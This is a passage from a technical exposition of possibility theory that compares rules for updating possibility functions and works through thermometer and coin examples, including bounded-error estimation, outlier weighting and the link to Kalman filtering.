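The largest joint possibility is 0.5, and the last three rules differ in how they raise it to 1. Dubois and Prade's rule raises only the top candidate, Dempster's rule multiplies every value by the same factor, and the Łukasiewicz rule adds 0.5 to every value. Vejnarová finds the Łukasiewicz rule strange, because it would give 0.5 even to a combination with joint possibility 0.

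De Cooman (1997), in *Possibility Theory II: Conditional Possibility*, unified the rules by defining conditional possibility through equations that parallel those for conditional probability. His approach works for a class of combining operations. It treats two solutions as equivalent if they lead to the same joint function, so Hisdal's range of answers is not a problem. The user still has to choose the operation, and can do so on several grounds.

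The choice between the minimum and the product depends partly on the kind of scale. *Graphical readings of possibilistic logic bases* (2013) reserves the minimum for possibilities that express only an order, and the product for numerical ones. Multiplying numbers makes no sense if only their order has meaning. But the minimum still compares a prior possibility with a likelihood, so the two need a common scale. Dubois and Prade's rule, which uses the minimum, gives 0.25, 1 and 0.2 with relative likelihoods but 0.1, 1 and 0.2 with the original likelihoods, so "no offset" drops from second place to last. The product rule gives the same answer either way.

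Repeated readings give a stronger reason not to use the minimum-based rule when readings are independent. The minimum-based posterior is 0.25, 1 and 0.2 after one reading of 2 °C, and it is the same after a hundred. That is right if the later readings copy the first, but a hundred independent readings are far better evidence against "no offset" than one.

Independence is another reason to favour the product. Vejnarová reports that under Dubois and Prade's rule, if learning either of two quantities leaves the possibilities of the other unchanged, one of the two must have possibility 1 at every value. Two thermometers that each have possibility 0.7 of reading high could therefore never count as independent. Hsia's *Possibilistic Conditioning and Propagation* (2013) derives the general scheme of distributing the shortfall from axioms about expectation and compares three rules that fit it, of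 which only Dempster's supports independent beliefs.

Peter Walley and De Cooman judged the rules in 1999 by treating possibilities as betting rates. *Coherent Models for Discrete Possibilistic Systems* (Janssen, de Cooman and Kerre, 1999) states Walley and De Cooman's theorem for two quantities with finitely many values. The joint and conditional possibilities are consistent as betting rates exactly when each conditional possibility lies between two limits. Dempster's rule gives the lower limit. The upper limit is the natural extension, the highest result from updating every probability distribution that the joint function allows. For the thermometer, the natural extension is 1 for all three offsets, so the possibility of "no offset" may be anything from 0.5 to 1, and Dubois and Prade's 0.25 is too low. Miranda and de Cooman, in *Epistemic independence in numerical possibility theory*, report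 that most of the published rules avoid a guaranteed loss but fail this stricter test. Dempster's rule is the most informative rule that passes it.

### Conservation of information

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif derive the product rule in two ways, neither of which starts from a conditioning rule. One derivation requires the information that goes into an update to equal the information that comes out.

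They first ask how much information a possibility a carries. The score S(a) should be 0 when a is 1, should grow as a falls, and should vary continuously. For independent pieces of evidence the scores should add, so that S(ab) = S(a) + S(b). The only functions that satisfy these conditions are S(a) = −k log a with k positive, and setting k = 1 merely fixes the unit. The balance at each candidate value x is then

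−log f(x) − log h(x) = −log g(x) − log c,

where h is the relative likelihood, g is the posterior and c is the consistency. Solving for g gives f(x)h(x)/c, which is the product rule. With natural logarithms, the thermometer's accounts look like this.

| Information | No offset | 1 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prior | 0 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| In the reading | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| In the posterior | 0.69 | 0 | 0.92 |
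| In the consistency | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In every column, the first two rows add up to the same total as the last two, up to rounding. Measured the same way, Dubois and Prade's posterior would contain 1.39 for no offset and 1.61 for 2 °C. Adding the 0.69 for the consistency gives more information than went in, so on this measure their rule creates information at those two offsets. The Łukasiewicz rule loses some there.

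The idea comes from the statistician Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 derived ordinary Bayesian updating by requiring that information be conserved. He measured information with a single average over all parameter values. By that measure, no rule can create information, and every rule except Bayes' loses some, even one whose posterior is closer to the truth. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif attribute this odd result to the averaging. Because one possibility function can be less informative than another at every value, they can measure information separately at each value. A rule can then create information at some values and lose it at others.

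The derivation assumes the product when it requires S(ab) = S(a) + S(b), because ab is the possibility of two independent pieces of evidence only if they are combined by multiplication. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif acknowledge this and note that the minimum would lead to a different update. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the product to the minimum. It does establish that someone who combines independent sources by multiplication should rescale by dividing by the supremum, and not, for instance, by raising only the top value to 1.

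### Five requirements on losses

The other derivation adapts work by Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker (2016), who asked how a probability distribution should change when the data supply a loss for each candidate instead of a likelihood. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif impose five requirements on the update of a possibility function.

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
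| Order | Updating on one loss and then on another gives the same result as updating once on their sum. |
| Restriction | Updating and then restricting to a set of candidates gives the same result as restricting first. Restricting means dropping the other candidates and dividing by the largest remaining possibility. |
| Monotonicity | Raising the loss throughout a set lowers the possibility of the set. |
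| Constant loss | A loss that is equal for all candidates changes nothing. |
| Shift | Adding a constant to the loss changes nothing. |

The shift requirement follows from two of the others, since adding a constant to the loss is equivalent to a later update on a constant loss. Monotonicity can only require that the possibility of the set never rises, not that it falls, because a set that contains the best-supported value before and after the change keeps possibility 1. Under this reading, a rule that ignores the data also satisfies the requirements.

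The proof starts with two candidates a and b. By the restriction requirement, the ratio of their posteriors does not depend on any other candidate. It can therefore depend only on the difference Δ between their losses and on the ratio t of their priors, so it is some function Φ(Δ, t). A third candidate then pins down Φ, since the ratio of a to the third candidate is the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to the third:

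Φ(Δ₁ + Δ₂, t₁t₂) = Φ(Δ₁, t₁)Φ(Δ₂, t₂).

A zero difference leaves the prior ratio unchanged, so setting Δ₂ = 0 and t₁ = 1 gives Φ(Δ, t) = g(Δ)t for some function g. The update therefore multiplies the prior ratio by g(Δ). The same equation implies that g(Δ) is the factor exp(−wΔ) from the earlier recipe for losses. If the loss is −log L(x) and the strength w is 1, the result is the product rule. Neither derivation fixes w, and the data cannot determine it either.

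Two of the requirements here assume the product. The order requirement makes losses add, which is the same as multiplying possibilities. Taking the larger of two losses would instead give the minimum of the two possibilities. The restriction requirement also assumes the product, because dividing by the largest remaining possibility is Dempster's rule applied to the information that the true value lies in the set.

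Dubois and Prade would restrict a possibility function by raising the largest remaining possibility to 1 and leaving the rest unchanged. If the 1 °C offset is dropped from their posterior of 0.25, 1 and 0.2, "no offset" rises to 1 and 2 °C stays at 0.2. Dropping 1 °C from the prior and then updating on the reading gives the same two values, so their rule passes the test when restriction is defined their way. It fails under the paper's definition, where 2 °C gets 0.8 if 1 °C is dropped after updating and 0.2 if it is dropped before. A defender of the minimum would therefore reject the paper's restriction requirement along with its conclusion.

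The product has better support when the noise distribution is known, because probability theory alone then justifies multiplying the likelihoods of independent readings. The only choice left is how to combine the resulting likelihood with the prior, and that choice doesn't matter if the prior is constant.

### Learning from a flat start

If the technician knew nothing about the offset and gave all three candidates possibility 1, the posterior after the reading would equal the relative likelihood: 0.25, 1 and 1. "No offset" would then be a quarter as well supported as each of the others.

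As with the cube, the technician would have learned nothing by starting from the set of all probability distributions and updating each one, because a distribution that puts all its probability on one offset still does so after the update.

The possibilistic rule treats the members differently because it compares how well they predicted the reading. The distribution that puts all its probability on "no offset" gave the reading a probability of 0.1, while the other two extreme distributions gave it 0.4, so the rule marks down the first. A defender of sets of distributions would see this comparison as an additional commitment, because each member represents a permissible opinion, and Bayes' rule revises each opinion without comparing its predictions with those of the others.

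Because of this difference, a posterior possibility is not an upper bound on the posterior probabilities that the prior allowed. Among people whose prior probabilities stay within the bounds set by the original possibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the highest probabilities for the three offsets after the reading are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The posterior possibilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.4. Someone who began certain that there was no offset remains certain after the reading, even though the posterior possibility of no offset is 0.5.

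Houssineau points out that the candidates can themselves be probability distributions, all with possibility 1 at the start. For the coin that landed heads 3 times in 12 tosses, each possible bias is a distribution over heads and tails. After the tosses, a bias of 0.25 has possibility 1 and a bias of 0.5 has possibility 0.21. Multiplying each bias by its possibility and taking the largest product gives heads on the next toss a credibility of 0.28, and the same calculation for tails gives 0.76. If these are taken as upper bounds on the two probabilities, the probability of heads is between 0.24 and 0.28.

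That range is much too narrow for 12 tosses. A bias of 0.5 is still fairly plausible, but it contributes only 0.21 × 0.5, or about 0.1, to the credibility of heads. The bounds also fail the usual consistency test for betting rates. Houssineau addresses this by keeping every bias whose posterior possibility exceeds a threshold ε, dropping the weights, and taking the largest probability among the remaining biases. With ε = 0.15, the remaining biases run from 0.07 to 0.53, a believable range for so few tosses. But the width of the range depends on ε, which the user has to choose.

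### When a possibility rises

The reading of 2 °C supported offsets of 1 °C and 2 °C equally, since both have likelihood 0.4. Yet the possibility of 2 °C rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Houssineau calls such a rise dilation. The possibility rose because it is measured relative to the best-supported value, which changed from no offset to 1 °C. Before the reading, 2 °C was a fifth as well supported as no offset. It was two fifths as well supported as 1 °C both before and after the reading.

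The possibility of a value rises when its relative likelihood exceeds the consistency c. If the prior and the data agree, c is close to 1, so the possibility of few values can rise. If they conflict, c is small, and the possibility of a value can rise even when its relative likelihood is low. Suppose the prior for a temperature is G(0, 1) and a reading has the relative likelihood G(4, 1). The consistency is then 0.018. A temperature of 1.2 °C has a relative likelihood of only 0.020, but this exceeds c, so its possibility rises from 0.49 to 0.53. The relative likelihood of 0 °C, the most possible value under the prior, is even lower.

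Starting from the constant function prevents dilation, since no possibility can rise above 1. Leaving out the rescaling also prevents it. The thermometer's posterior would then be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.2, and a maximum below 1 would be read as a sign that the true explanation may not be on the list. Houssineau describes this as accepting an open world.

Dilation need not make the description as a whole vaguer. In the temperature example the posterior is G(2, 0.71), so the area under the curve falls from 2.51 to 1.77 °C even though the possibility of some values rises. The log posterior is the log prior plus the log likelihood, minus a constant, so the curvatures of the log prior and log likelihood add at every fixed value. A conflict between prior and data moves the peak but does not change the summed curvature.

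A Bayesian can take this argument further with a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Let these have possibilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.9, so that "trick coin" has possibility 0.9. If one toss lands heads, multiplying each possibility by its likelihood gives 0.5 for fair, 0.9 for two-headed and 0 for two-tailed. Dividing by the largest product raises "trick coin" to 1 and lowers "fair" to 0.56. Tails has the same effect, with the two trick coins exchanged. The possibility of a trick coin therefore rises whichever way the coin lands, and this is predictable before the toss. A Bayesian with the same prior proportions gives a trick coin a probability of 0.64 both before and after the toss. The Bayesian probability of a hypothesis cannot rise on every outcome, because the average of the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome, equals the prior.

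With a known noise distribution, a set of candidates can rise on every outcome, but a single candidate cannot. A single value would have to give each outcome a probability above that outcome's credibility. This is impossible because its probabilities add up to 1, while the credibilities add up to at least 1, since the best-supported value alone contributes that much. The argument does not apply to the trick coin because the supremum over the set can come from a different member after each outcome. The same was true of the hidden switch.

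### Large samples

In ordinary statistics, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes what happens to a posterior distribution as data accumulate. Under suitable conditions it becomes Gaussian, with a peak near the maximum likelihood estimate (the value with the highest likelihood), and the prior ceases to matter. Hieu and colleagues prove a version for possibility functions. The data are n independent draws from a probability distribution with a fixed unknown parameter, whose true value is θ₀. The theorem has three conditions:

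- The candidate values form a closed, bounded and convex set (with a single parameter, an interval that includes its endpoints).
- The true value θ₀ belongs to this set, and the maximum likelihood estimate converges to it.
- The prior possibility function is continuous and positive near θ₀.

Let ℓ be the logarithm of the likelihood of all n observations. The observed information J is minus the second derivative of ℓ at the maximum likelihood estimate, so it measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. For large n and a single parameter, the posterior possibility function is approximately

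G(θ₀ + ℓ′(θ₀)/J, 1/√J).

The centre is θ₀ plus a correction that depends on the sample, and it lies close to the maximum likelihood estimate.

The log-likelihood ℓ has n terms, so its curvature grows in proportion to n, while the prior's contribution stays fixed. As n grows, only values within a distance of order 1/√n from the estimate keep an appreciable possibility. Over that range a continuous prior is nearly constant and ℓ is nearly a parabola. The exponential of a downward parabola, rescaled to peak at 1, is a Gaussian possibility function. In their 2019 version of the theorem, Houssineau and colleagues note that the calculation is the same whether the likelihood is a probability distribution or a possibility function. The prior alone determines which of the two the posterior is.

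Suppose the prior for a coin's bias is G(0.5, 0.1), which strongly favours a nearly fair coin. After 3 heads in 12 tosses, the posterior peaks at 0.42, closer to the prior's 0.5 than to the observed frequency of 0.25. After 300 heads in 1,200 tosses, it peaks at 0.254. The posterior also gets closer to a Gaussian as the number of tosses grows. With a flat prior, the value two spreads above the peak has possibility 0.21 after 12 tosses and 0.147 after 1,200, compared with 0.135 for an exact Gaussian.

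The condition on the prior is needed because a value with prior possibility 0 keeps possibility 0 whatever the data. The true value must also lie in the interior of the set of candidates, not on its edge. For example, if a coin can never land heads, after n tails a probability p of heads has relative likelihood (1 − p)ⁿ. This function is highest at the edge, p = 0, and falls off like exp(−np), so it never becomes Gaussian.

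Where the theorem holds, an ordinary Bayesian posterior approaches a Gaussian with the same centre and spread. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 spreads either side of the centre, then contains the values whose possibility is at least 0.147. The match depends on the assumed noise distribution being right, because J is calculated from the assumed likelihood rather than from the actual scatter of the readings.

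## Estimating a quantity when the noise distribution is unknown

The technician who estimated a thermometer's offset had a record of long tests, which showed how often each size of scatter occurs. Many instruments have no such record. Suppose the technician lowers an old, untested thermometer into a well, where the water stays at one temperature, and reads 10.1, 9.8, 10.3, 10.0 and 12.0 °C. Without a noise distribution there is no likelihood, so the technician needs another way to turn a reading into evidence about the temperature. One option is a noise function, a possibility function for the error of a single reading. Another is to assume that the errors are random draws from a distribution with a shape the technician picks and an unknown spread.

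### A bound on the error

Suppose the maker guarantees that the error never exceeds 0.5 °C. The noise function is then 1 from −0.5 to 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, so a reading of 10.1 °C gives possibility 1 to every temperature from 9.6 to 10.6 °C and 0 to the rest. Multiplying the functions for several readings leaves only the temperatures that all of them allow. Among the first four readings, the highest, 10.3 °C, excludes temperatures below 9.8 °C, and the lowest, 9.8 °C, excludes those above 10.3 °C. Every temperature from 9.8 to 10.3 °C still has possibility 1. Engineers call this bounded-error estimation.

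The fifth reading allows only temperatures from 11.5 to 12.5 °C, and no temperature lies in both intervals. The product is therefore 0 everywhere, so the consistency is 0 and there is no posterior. If the water stayed at one temperature, at least one error exceeded 0.5 °C and the guarantee is false.

As long as the guarantee holds, the true temperature is within 0.5 °C of every reading, so it lies in the interval that remains. This is true even if the errors are not independent, or if the thermometer always reads 0.3 °C too high.

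The width of the interval is 1 °C minus the gap between the highest and lowest readings, so the answer looks more precise the more the readings disagree. If the fifth reading had been 10.75 °C, the interval would have shrunk to [10.25, 10.3], and the technician would have reported the temperature to within 0.05 °C because of the most suspicious reading. If the errors in fact never exceed 0.2 °C, the readings never differ by more than 0.4 °C, and the interval stays at least 0.6 °C wide even after a million readings. The average of bounded errors also did not improve with more readings.

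The method also works for a quantity that changes. In *Smoothing and filtering with a class of outer measures*, Houssineau and Bishop (2017) update a set of possible states to include every state the system could reach from it. If the water can warm or cool by at most 0.2 °C in a day, [9.8, 10.3] becomes [9.6, 10.5] the next morning. A new reading of 10.7 °C then narrows this to [10.2, 10.5].

### A Gaussian noise function

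Suppose instead that the technician has no guarantee, but finds an error of 0.25 °C unremarkable and an error of 1 °C almost incredible. G(0, 0.25) expresses this, since it gives an error of 1 °C a possibility of 0.0003. The product rule then gives G(10.05, 0.125) for the first four readings, which peaks at their mean, and G(10.44, 0.11) for all five.

The new centre is higher than four of the five readings, and the old centre of 10.05 °C now has a possibility of only 0.002. The spread has shrunk even though the readings now disagree badly. As with two conflicting reports, only the consistency shows the conflict, falling from 0.35 after four readings to about 10⁻¹¹ after five.

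Consistency falls as readings accumulate even when nothing is wrong, so a small value should be compared with what is typical for that number of readings. If the errors were random and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25 °C, a typical consistency for n readings would be exp(−(n − 1)/2), which is about 0.14 for five readings and 3 × 10⁻²² for a hundred. A consistency of 10⁻¹¹ is therefore alarming for five readings, since such errors would produce a value that low in only about one in four billion sets.

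### A noise function with a sharp peak

The function exp(−|e|/b) penalises an error e in proportion to its size instead of its square. The product for a candidate temperature m is exp(−D/b), where D is the sum of the distances from m to the readings. Raising m slightly increases its distance from every reading below it and reduces its distance from every reading above it by the same amount. D is therefore smallest when equally many readings lie on each side, so the median is the best-supported value. This is any temperature from 10.0 to 10.1 °C for the first four readings, and 10.1 °C for all five.

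The fifth reading pulls the estimate upwards no harder than any other reading above the estimate. If it had been 20 °C instead of 12 °C, the possibilities of all temperatures below 12 °C would have stayed the same. With the Gaussian function, the pull grows with distance, and a reading of 20 °C would have moved the centre to 12.04 °C. The protection against bad readings ends once they make up half of the total. It also depends on the shape, which the technician chose without evidence about the tails.

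### Random noise of unknown spread

The technician may be willing to assume more, namely that the errors are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on 0, with an unknown standard deviation s. Now there is a likelihood. Let v be the mean squared deviation of the n readings from their mean. The likelihood of a temperature m and a standard deviation s is proportional to

s^(−n) exp(−n(v + (mean − m)²)/(2s²)).

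Starting from the constant function for both unknowns, the technician removes s by taking the supremum. For a given m, the best s satisfies s² = v + (mean − m)². Substituting it and rescaling the result to peak at 1 gives

f(m) = (1 + (mean − m)²/v)^(−n/2).

This is the density of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, rescaled to peak at 1. It is the standard curve for the mean of a Gaussian with unknown spread. A Bayesian who starts from a prior density proportional to 1/s gets the same curve by integration.

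The best-supported s is √v, which is 0.18 °C after four readings and 0.80 °C after five. The fifth reading still moves the centre to 10.44 °C, but the function now widens, so 10.05 °C keeps a possibility of 0.58. Houssineau and Nott (2022), in *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory*, do the same calculation for quantities with several components, also starting from the constant function. The best-supported covariance matrix is the several-component version of v.

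The table compares the four treatments, with b = 0.25 °C in the function with a sharp peak.

| Assumption about the error | Best value, four readings | Possibility at least 0.15 | Best value, five readings | Possibility at least 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 °C | 9.8 to 10.3 | 9.8 to 10.3 | none | none |
| G(0, 0.25) | 10.05 | 9.81 to 10.29 | 10.44 | 10.22 to 10.66 |
| exp(−\|e\|/0.25) | 10.0 to 10.1 | 9.78 to 10.32 | 10.1 | 9.88 to 10.39 |
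| Random Gaussian, unknown s | 10.05 | 9.82 to 10.28 | 10.44 | 9.59 to 11.29 |

After four readings the choice hardly matters, because all four regions are about half a degree wide and centred in the same place. After the fifth, depending on the choice, the technician gets no answer, a narrow region in the wrong place, a region that has barely moved, or a wide one.

### Why readings cannot set the spread of a noise function

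The readings determined s when the noise was random and Gaussian, but the same approach fails for the spread of the noise function G(0, s). If we give s the constant possibility function and take the supremum over s, the technician learns nothing about the temperature. For any temperature m, the product exp(−n(v + (mean − m)²)/(2s²)) rises towards 1 as s grows, so every temperature has possibility 1.

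The two calculations differ only in a factor of 1/s for each reading, which comes from the Gaussian density. A wider density is lower at its centre because it must integrate to 1, so it gives a lower likelihood for readings that lie close together. Rescaling the density to peak at 1 removes this factor, so any set of errors is at least as possible under G(0, 2) as under G(0, 0.8). For the five readings, the table gives the consistency under each noise function and the relative likelihood of the same s for random Gaussian noise.

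| s (°C) | Consistency under G(0, s) | Relative likelihood of s, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.00004 |

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif prove the general version of this result for the strength w, which sets the spread of a Gaussian noise function. The consistency never rises as w increases, so choosing the w with the highest consistency always selects the weakest evidence available. The same holds for the strength of a prior built from a penalty. They accept this result because they see strength as how firmly somebody knows something, and "one cannot learn how well one knows something". High consistency is therefore not a sign of a good model, just as it is not a sign of good reports. Houssineau and colleagues expected this to make it harder to choose between models and easier to check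 whether a prior conflicts with the data.

An informative prior for s does not restore what the rescaling removed. If the technician gives spreads up to 0.25 °C possibility 1 and larger spreads possibility 0.25/s, the supremum over s then exists, and the result is (1 + (mean − m)²/v)^(−1/2). The exponent is 1/2 instead of n/2 because the prior supplies the factor 1/s once, not once per reading. For the five readings, temperatures from 5.2 to 15.7 °C have a possibility of at least 0.15. If v stayed the same, a thousand more readings would not narrow this range.

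When both the prior and the noise function come from penalties, the ratio of the penalties' strengths determines the best value, and their overall size determines its precision. Suppose the technician remembers the well being at about 10 °C and penalises a temperature m by (m − 10)² and by its squared distance from each reading. If both penalties have equal strength, the best value is 10.37 °C. Doubling both strengths leaves it there but narrows every level set by a factor of √2. Ordinary penalised estimation needs only the ratio, so methods for choosing the ratio do not help with the overall size. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif recommend choosing the overall size by calibration, which means adjusting w until the level sets contain a chosen share of readings that the technician has held back. This requires spare readings and treats the errors as having stable frequencies, which the technician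 had hoped not to assume.

### Many unknown means

Random noise allows the technician to estimate s, but eliminating other unknowns by taking a supremum over them can make the estimate badly wrong. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published the classic example in 1948. A workshop uses one gauge to measure each of many rods twice. The gauge's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation s, which the workshop wants to estimate. Each rod adds two readings and one new unknown, its length.

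Taking the supremum over each rod's length sets that length to the midpoint of the two readings. If the readings differ by d, each deviates from the midpoint by d/2, so the estimate of s² is the average of d²/4. Since d is the difference between two independent errors, d² averages 2s², and the estimate settles at s²/2, half the true value. With typical data, adding rods shrinks the possibility of the true s, which is about 0.82 to the power of the number of rods, or 0.145 for ten rods and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for a hundred. The large-sample theorem does not apply, because the number of unknowns grows with the data.

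The readings 102 and 104 that produced a marginalisation paradox were one such pair. Taking the supremum added a factor of 1/s there, and here it adds one for every rod. A workshop that keeps only the difference between each rod's two readings avoids these factors, and its estimate converges to the true s. So does the estimate of a Bayesian who integrates over each rod's length with a uniform density. But integrating with the prior from Jeffreys's general rule again gives s²/2 for the variance. Anyone who estimates an instrument's noise by measuring many objects a few times each should work from the differences between readings of the same object, whichever theory they prefer.

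### Giving less weight to readings that conflict

Houssineau and Nott use consistency to protect an estimate from outliers, which are readings with errors far larger than the model allows for. They process the readings one at a time, weighting each reading's relative likelihood by its consistency with the posterior so far. A reading that fits perfectly gets full weight, and one that conflicts totally has no effect. The table shows the results for the five readings, with Gaussian noise of spread 0.25 °C and a constant prior.

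| Reading (°C) | Consistency with the posterior so far | Centre afterwards (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 1 | 10.10 |
| 9.8 | 0.70 | 9.98 |
| 10.3 | 0.59 | 10.06 |
| 10.0 | 0.98 | 10.04 |
| 12.0 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.04 |

The consistency measures only conflict, whereas the corresponding Bayesian quantity, the average likelihood under the prior, also penalises vague priors. The average likelihood would not work as a weight because it falls towards 0 as the prior gets wider, even for an ordinary reading. If the unknown has d components, Houssineau and Nott take the d-th root of the consistency, because consistencies multiply across components. Without the root, ten components with a consistency of 0.7 each would give the reading a strength of 0.03.

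The method needs no tuning, but it discards good evidence. The first four readings count as only 3.27, and the final spread is 0.138 °C instead of 0.125 °C. To limit this loss, Houssineau and Nott add a threshold above which a reading counts in full. They keep the weight of readings below the threshold above 0, because otherwise the estimate could never recover from an early outlier.

The order of the readings also matters. If the technician had read 12.0 °C first, the posterior would have been G(12, 0.25), each of the four good readings would have had a strength below 0.00001, and the estimate would have stayed at 12.0 °C. Houssineau and Nott acknowledge that the first reading has to be a good one. Processing the readings as a single batch does not help, because the consistency of a batch with a constant prior is 1 however much its readings conflict, so the estimate goes back to 10.44 °C.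 With an informative prior, one outlier can lower the weight of a whole batch. Some problems still need batches, since a single coin toss gives almost no evidence about whether the coin is the one tossed earlier.

Hard limits cause another difficulty, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. Suppose the posterior is G(10.05, 0.125) and the technician then reads 12.0 °C with an error of at most 0.5 °C. The consistency is positive but very small, and the weakened reading still excludes everything below 11.5 °C, so the estimate jumps to 11.5 °C. Houssineau and Nott replace the zeros with tails that fall exponentially, which requires choosing how fast they fall.

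The method used earlier for laboratories that may have measured the wrong sample does not depend on the order of the readings. If "this reading is a gross error" has possibility 0.01, each reading's function becomes the larger of the Gaussian and 0.01. The product of the five functions then peaks at 10.05 °C, and 12.0 °C has a possibility of 3 × 10⁻⁶. However, the technician has to choose the value 0.01, and Houssineau and Nott wanted to avoid that kind of choice.

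Neither device distinguishes an outlier from a real change. If warm water had entered the well, 12.0 °C would be correct, and only later readings could show it. Houssineau and Nott therefore include "the level has just changed" as a hypothesis, with possibility 0.0025 at each step. On a well-known series of borehole measurements, their method classed four rapid jumps as changes, whereas an earlier robust method had classed them as outliers. They conclude that both interpretations are defensible.

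### The same numbers as Gaussian Bayes

The main objection to using a Gaussian noise function is that it gives the same centre and spread as a Bayesian analysis with Gaussian noise. A Bayesian who assumes random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 °C and a flat prior gets a posterior with centre 10.44 and standard deviation 0.11 after the five readings. The technician gets G(10.44, 0.11), which is wrong by the same amount.

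The match extends to the Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings. The filter alternates between widening the current estimate to allow for movement and shifting it towards the new reading. Suppose the current estimate is 10.05 °C with spread 0.125, and both the water's daily change and the reading error have spread 0.25. The variance before the next reading is 0.125² + 0.25² = 0.078. The filter then moves the estimate 0.078/(0.078 + 0.0625) = 0.56 of the way to the reading. After a reading of 10.5 °C, the estimate is 10.30 °C with spread 0.19.

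Houssineau and Bishop prove that the possibilistic calculation gives exactly these numbers when the movement is linear and Gaussian possibility functions describe the prior, the movement and the reading. Its estimate and spread are therefore no more robust to modelling errors than those of the probabilistic filter, and no less accurate when the Gaussian model is right. Houssineau and Bishop point out that one might have expected both differences, since the possibilistic filter starts from weaker information. *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* contains a similar result for estimating a whole curve from scattered points. The estimated curve and its spread equal those of the usual probabilistic method, whether the errors are fixed unknowns with a Gaussian possibility function or random draws with a Gaussian distribution.

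These theorems show that Kalman's formulas rest on weaker assumptions than engineers thought, which a supporter can read as good news. Someone tracking aircraft, for example, doesn't have to believe that pilots turn at random. But the technician wanted an estimate that would be reliable even though the noise distribution was unknown, and the theorems show that G(0, 0.25) is as fragile as the Gaussian distribution it replaced. The assumption is now about how possible each noise value is instead of how often it occurs, but the fifth reading distorts the estimate just as much.

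### What probability offers instead

Statisticians have long had ways to handle outliers within probability, such as assuming a noise distribution with heavier tails. If the errors are random draws from a double-exponential distribution of unknown width b, the density contains a factor 1/b, so the readings determine b as well as the temperature. Taking the supremum over b gives a best temperature of 10.1 °C, which is the median of the readings, and temperatures from 9.71 to 10.62 °C have a possibility of at least 0.15. With the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are even heavier, the best temperature is 10.06 °C, and an outlier has less influence the further it is from the other readings.

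Either density, rescaled to peak at 1, could also serve as a noise function and would give the same best temperature for the same fixed width. So both theories can get robustness from the tails, but only the probabilistic version also estimates the width. Its weakness is that five readings contain almost no information about the shape of the tails. The assumed shape also affects the estimate. If the technician assumed uniform noise with unknown limits, the best temperature would be 10.9 °C, which is midway between the extreme readings and worse than the mean.

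A simpler remedy is to estimate the noise from the residuals, the differences between the readings and a first estimate. The residuals from the median have sizes 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 1.9 °C. Their median is 0.2 °C, which corresponds to a Gaussian standard deviation of 0.30 °C. The last reading is more than six standard deviations from the median, so the technician can set it aside and average the rest. With thousands of readings, the technician could even estimate the shape of the noise distribution from the residuals. The approach works poorly with few readings, and it cannot detect an error that all readings share, because such an error leaves the residuals unchanged.

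Loss-based Bayes, also called generalised Bayes, is the closest alternative. It multiplies a prior density by exp(−w × loss) and rescales the result to total 1, without assuming that the exponential is a noise distribution. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif compare it with the possibilistic update on a deliberately wrong model, using squared loss to fit a straight line through the origin to data from a curve. The two posteriors have the same centre and spread, and both methods require the analyst to choose w, since neither update determines it. Loss-based Bayes has an advantage here because several groups have published methods for calibrating w.

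Possibility functions have an advantage when the loss is capped. Treating each reading as a possible gross error with possibility 0.01 caps its loss, so the product over the readings never falls below a fixed positive value, however far the candidate temperature is from them. On an unbounded scale, a uniform prior density would then give an infinite integral and no posterior. A technician using possibility functions can start from the constant function without this problem. The advantage is narrow, since a Bayesian can restrict the temperatures of a well to a finite range.

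### Where a possibility function earns its place

Possibility functions are most useful when the error is not drawn afresh at random for each reading. Kimchaiwong and colleagues argue that in many tracking problems the main uncertainties are the starting state, forces that the model leaves out and a shortage of data. None of these has a measurable frequency, so any noise distribution for them would be invented. An invented distribution can make an estimate look more precise than the known error limits justify. For example, someone who converts limits of ±0.5 °C into a standard deviation of 0.29 °C, as for a uniform distribution, and then averages a hundred readings will report the temperature to within about 0.06 °C.

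Suppose the water is at exactly 10.0 °C, but the thermometer reads 0.3 °C too high, with a further scatter of at most 0.1 °C. A hundred readings fall between 10.2 and 10.4 °C. Treating the noise as random and Gaussian with unknown spread gives a region about 0.02 °C wide around 10.3 °C, far from the true temperature. Assuming heavy tails or checking residuals does not help, because no reading looks unusual. The manufacturer's error bound of 0.5 °C gives the interval [9.9, 10.7] °C, which is wide but contains the true temperature.

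The bound protects the technician here; using a possibility function would not be enough by itself. With G(0, 0.25) and the product rule, the hundred readings give G(10.3, 0.025), which assigns the true temperature a possibility of about 10⁻³¹. The minimum rule assigns it 0.30. As with the surveyor's stretched tape, a technician who suspects a shared error should use the minimum rule or a bound, or include the offset as a separate unknown, described for example by G(0, 0.3). With the offset included, the product rule is safe for the remaining scatter, and the final spread never falls below 0.3 °C, however many readings there are.

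The other advantage that supporters cite is that conflict between the readings and the assumed noise stays visible. The bound gave an empty set after the fifth reading, and the Gaussian noise function gave a consistency of 10⁻¹¹. Bayesians have their own checks, and a Bayesian who assumed uniform noise within 0.5 °C would have found that every temperature had likelihood 0. Estimating the spread hides the conflict. When s was treated as unknown, a reading 2 °C away from the others led to a larger s with no sign of a problem, and a Bayesian who integrated over s would have got the same curve. Fixing the noise function in advance therefore has a drawback, but it lets the technician test that function against the readings.

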